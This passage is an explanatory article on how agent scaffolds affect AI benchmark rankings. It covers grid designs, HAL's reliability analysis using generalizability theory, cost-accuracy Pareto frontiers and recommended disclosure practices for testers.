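The usual solution is to choose a bare scaffold, which has fewer design choices that could favour a particular model. Published SWE-bench Verified scores collected by Guo and colleagues give this some support. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold. But two scores for versions of GPT-5 in different scaffolds were 7.2 points apart, although the model versions and settings also differed. A bare scaffold may therefore hold some models back more than others, and its ranking is only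 certain to apply to that scaffold.

Another option is to run each model in the best scaffold available for it, which is often its maker's own. This setup is closer to what customers buy, and its score is closer to the maximum capability that safety assessors want to measure. But it favors companies that put more work into tuning, so a company with fifty engineers working on its scaffold could beat a rival with a better model but only three. Trying many setups also inflates the best score, since some will score higher by luck.

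Testers can give every model the same tuning budget and take the final score from held-out tasks, but this can't offset the months of work a maker has already put into its scaffold. Buyers have no reason to mind, because they benefit from that work.

The third design is a grid, in which every model runs in every scaffold. Starace's GAIA experiment was a grid of five models and three scaffolds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses the same design to separate the model's contribution to scientific tasks from the scaffold's. Only a grid can show whether a scaffold helps all models or just some. In this invented example, scaffolds P and Q each raise scores by an average of 10 points over a plain scaffold.

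| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold P | Scaffold Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Model Y | 50% | 60% | 68% |

Scaffold P adds 10 points to each model, so X stays 10 points ahead of Y. Scaffold Q adds 2 points to X and 18 to Y, so Y overtakes X. Statisticians call this uneven effect an interaction.

Grids can require a lot of testing, since ten models in five scaffolds need 50 complete tests. But Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that two models in two scaffolds are enough for a minimal grid, if the tester keeps the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same. A grid that small can show an interaction between those models and scaffolds, but not how common such interactions are.

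### HAL's grid

HAL's leaderboard uses a much larger grid. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work rarely allowed such comparisons, because it had tested four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks.

They made 21,730 runs with nine models on the nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Running the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, because they estimated that testing it there would cost about $20,000.

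Most benchmarks in the grid had only one scaffold, and only three had two after HAL withdrew the τ-bench scaffold with leaked examples. On two of these three, CORE-Bench Hard and a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, HAL compared a specialist scaffold with its own Generalist. The specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which could be chance, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Liu later traced much of a similar gap on τ-bench to runs that the software never graded, so the results on these two benchmarks should also be checked for ungraded runs.

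In the third, Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

### Separating models from scaffolds

HAL has kept growing. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 of its runs, covering 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement for working out how much of a student's mark reflects the student and how much reflects the choice of questions and examiner.

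For each benchmark, they assumed that an agent's chance p of solving a task follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = average + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises as success becomes more likely. The task term is high for easy tasks, and the model term is high for models that do well everywhere. The model×scaffold term is a model's extra advantage or disadvantage in a particular scaffold. Fitting this equation to the runs gives an estimate of each term's variance.

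When models X and Y run in the same scaffold on the same tasks, the scaffold term is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract Y's log-odds from X's. A scaffold that adds 0.4 to every model's log-odds therefore leaves their order unchanged. Task difficulty also cancels, although it is a much larger source of variation. In one set of fits to all nine benchmarks together, it made up about 33% of the variance, while lasting differences between models made up only about 3%. Interactions that involve the model do not cancel and can change the order.

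Hardy and colleagues define ranking reliability as

R = V_M / (V_M + V_TM/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns)),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_TM the task-by-model variance, V_MS the model-by-scaffold variance and V_E the remaining variance. The test has n tasks and s scaffolds. R runs from 0 to 1 and is the squared correlation between a model's measured standing and the standing it would have across all similar tasks and scaffolds.

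R is easier to interpret when converted to the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly. If the terms are normally distributed, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, which is 50% when R is 0 and 100% when R is 1.

### Why more tasks stop helping

Adding tasks shrinks only the parts of the formula that are divided by n. With unlimited tasks, R reaches a ceiling of

V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s).

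Suppose the model variance is 1 and the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5. The ceiling on reliability is then 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one scaffold and 1/1.125, or 0.89, with four. Even if every agent were measured perfectly, only about 80% of model pairs would be in the right order with one scaffold, and about 89% with four.

The next table shows how quickly a test approaches these ceilings when the task-by-model variance is 1 and the remaining variance is 3.29, the fixed value for this kind of equation.

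| Tasks | R with one scaffold | R with four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Testing a model on 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds takes 200 runs and gives a reliability of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for 500 runs on 500 tasks in one scaffold.

An interaction half as large as the model variance is realistic. The central estimates in the joint fit by Hardy and colleagues imply a ratio of about 0.49 for a typical HAL benchmark, though this figure is very uncertain.

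When the aim is to rank whole agents, the scaffold and its interaction with the model are part of what the tester wants to measure, so their variances count as real differences between agents instead of as error. If the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance is 1, then 50 tasks rank whole agents with a reliability of 0.95, while the same runs in one scaffold would rank the models with a reliability of only 0.63.

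### What the HAL data show

The estimates for the nine benchmarks follow this pattern.

| Benchmark | Whole agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
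| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability for whole agents ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, which means the benchmarks put roughly 92% to 98% of pairs of agents in the right order. For models, it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, or roughly 63% to 87% of pairs. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by less than 0.1 on every benchmark.

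Hardy and colleagues also estimated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% intervals are very wide. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard runs from 0.631 to 0.947, and the one for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so scaffolds on that benchmark could agree hardly at all or moderately well. Most of the paper's charts show 68% intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals many readers expect.

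The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on just one benchmark each. Data from two scaffolds can show how well those two suit different models, but they give little idea of how well a third would.

The estimates for τ-bench and SciCode have further problems. The τ-bench data include the scaffold that HAL withdrew. That scaffold's leaked examples seem to have helped only some models, and the analysis would count this uneven benefit as a model-by-scaffold interaction. On SciCode, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and the estimated reliability drops when Hardy and colleagues calculate it from percentages instead of log-odds. SciCode's second place in the table is therefore weak evidence that it ranks models well.

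Reliability also depends on which models the tester compares. A benchmark that easily separates a weak model from a strong one may fail to rank five leading models of similar ability, because V_M is smaller for that group. Hardy and colleagues stress that a low value doesn't mean the benchmark measures something unimportant.

The formula for the ceiling doesn't depend on any of these estimates. When scaffolds suit some models better than others, adding tasks will not remove the resulting error, but the size of that error on any one benchmark is still very uncertain.

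### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks to find out which model is best at agent work in general. A model may be unusually good at airline bookings, for example, and more airline tasks would only measure that strength more precisely. They project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

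They estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000.

They checked their estimates of model ability against four benchmarks outside the HAL data. On average, the estimates put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside benchmark, compared with about 73% for a plain average of HAL scores. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant.

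A safety assessor often needs to know whether a score exceeds a threshold, and in that case the scaffold's effect no longer cancels out. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score doesn't change their ranking but could push several models over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that the HAL scores were much less reliable as absolute numbers than as rankings, with absolute reliability near zero on several benchmarks.

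### Do models keep their order in a new scaffold?

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, which seems to contradict these results. The paper uses data from seven HAL benchmarks and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. In the most relevant test, Ndzomga excluded one scaffold, used the agents in the other scaffolds to choose a subset of tasks, and measured how well results on that subset predicted the full-benchmark ranks of the agents in the excluded scaffold.

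With the best selection method for each benchmark, the subset ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. It was worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the test held out one agent at a time instead of a whole scaffold.

The two papers address different questions. Ndzomga compared each agent's rank on some of the tasks with its rank on all of them. An agent that ranks high because of its scaffold has that advantage in both rankings. The subset results also count toward the full score, which further raises the agreement between the rankings. The experiment therefore supports the finding that benchmarks rank whole agents reliably, but it doesn't test whether models keep their order in a new scaffold.

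Ndzomga also argues that rankings are safer than scores because adding a constant to every score, or stretching the scale, leaves the order intact. This holds if a scaffold affects all models in the same way, but the order can change if the effect depends on the model.

The method could still reduce the number of runs a grid needs. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help to rank them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the runs saved could be used to test a second scaffold. The method would be a poor choice for a safety assessor, because it drops the tasks that no earlier agent could solve, which are the ones the assessor cares about most. Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute capability.

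Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold changed how models ranked, since a scaffold that helped some models hindered others. Zhang and colleagues also found changes in ranking when they tested three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per task. Their minimal scaffold had no retries and kept the full history. The improved scaffold added retries and shortened the history, and the full one also added self-checks and the ability to return to a saved state.

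| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranks first in each scaffold. With three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds, there are nine chances for two models to swap places, and they did so in six. Six is the maximum because two models can only be in one of two orders, so their order must be the same in at least two of the three scaffolds. Each pair of models can therefore swap in at most two of the three scaffold comparisons.

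Chance could easily produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence of reordering. If the three models were equally good and luck decided their order in each scaffold, all six reversals would appear about 47% of the time. Luck is a serious alternative explanation because Zhang and colleagues chose these models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard. The grid gives much better evidence that the full scaffold helps all three models, since each scored at least 8.5 points higher with it than with the minimal one.

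Zhang and colleagues found that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, but they had picked three similar models and three deliberately different scaffolds. If they had included a weak model and used three similar scaffolds, the variance between models would have been the larger of the two. They don't claim that the ratio is universal.

They also cite a case from SWE-bench Pro, where adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the tool raised every model's score by 2.1 to 2.2 points. If both models had it, they could have swapped places only if their original scores were within about 0.1 points of each other. If only one had it, the comparison doesn't show an interaction between model and tool.

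Models with similar scores can easily change order when the scaffold changes, but such changes are hard to distinguish from noise. A large lead is more likely to survive, because the new scaffold would have to favour the weaker model by more than that lead to reverse the order.

### Comparing cost and accuracy together

Two agents may also differ in price, and the more expensive one is not always better. HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and draws a line called the Pareto frontier through the best option at each budget. An agent is below the frontier if another agent, or a mix of agents, would solve more tasks for the same money.

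Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task, B solves 60% at $5 and C solves 50% at $4. Neither A nor B is both cheaper and more accurate than C. But a company that sent a random quarter of its tasks to A and the rest to B would solve 55% of them at an average of $4 per task, the same as C costs, so C is below the frontier.

On average, fewer than a third of the models Kapoor and colleagues tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model they tested was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest per token, was on it for seven. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. HAL's Generalist was cheaper than the specialist scaffold in 20 of 24 comparisons, so it could be the better choice for some budgets despite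 its lower accuracy.

An agent on the frontier may still be a poor choice. HAL's frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a company can always choose not to use an agent. The agent that solves the most tasks per dollar is therefore always on the frontier, even if it solves very few. All failures also count the same on the frontier, although an agent that declines a task does much less harm than one that leaks a customer's credit card number.

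Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when HAL measured cost in dollars and for three when it measured cost in tokens. Publishing token counts lets readers recalculate the frontier with current prices, if the counts are correct. Liu found double counting in HAL's costs, which could have moved some agents off the frontier.

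### What testers should disclose

Readers can judge these comparisons only if they know how each agent was run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and the version of one scaffold was no longer easy to identify. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

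They then scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four for plain models. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described each of five things: the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the causes of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the plain-model papers 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, and the original SWE-bench and GAIA papers scored lowest at 0.20 each.

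None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified its environment with a digest, a code calculated from the exact contents of the software image. Several instead gave a tag, a label that the maintainers can later move to a different image.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot. One person scored the papers in a single pass, and for two of them could read only the abstract and the public code repository. Some scores are also debatable, such as the 0 that SWE-bench got for its scaffold, since the paper tested models without one. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later reports of agents' scores, which may disclose more or less.

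Their template for reporting a result, with a few additions from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) and other papers, gives a reasonable minimum:

- the version of the benchmark and of the grader, and the number of tasks if the tester used a subset
- the name and version of the scaffold, its prompts and tools, how it shortens long histories, and the digest of the environment
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and whether the agent had internet access
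- the exact model, its reasoning and sampling settings, the company that hosted it and the date of the test
- the number of runs per task and the rule for combining them, such as an average or the best of several
- the tokens, tool calls, time and money used, with the prices on that date
- the number of failures from each cause, including crashes and runs that the software never graded
- the result of every run on every task, in a file that other people can analyse.

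The date matters because companies sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it. Other researchers can use the results for each task to calculate margins of error and repeat analyses like those of Ndzomga and of Hardy and colleagues. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues would add a list of important decisions, such as when to retry a failed download, showing whether the model or the scaffold makes each one.

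With a list like this, readers could probably explain why three sources give Claude Opus 4.5 three different scores on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's own scaffold. Most of the list takes little effort to produce, because software can record the settings automatically during each run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have published small patches that do this for two open-source agents.

Under the template, companies that want to keep their prompts secret can publish a hash instead, a short code that changes if the prompt changes. Outsiders can then check whether two tests used the same prompt, but they can't repeat the test without the prompt itself.

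Disclosure also does little to stop a developer from choosing a flattering scaffold, a problem that Zhang and colleagues do not resolve. A developer could test ten scaffolds, publish the best result and still fill in every item on the list truthfully. Testers should also state how many setups they tried and whether they chose among them using the same tasks that produced the final score.
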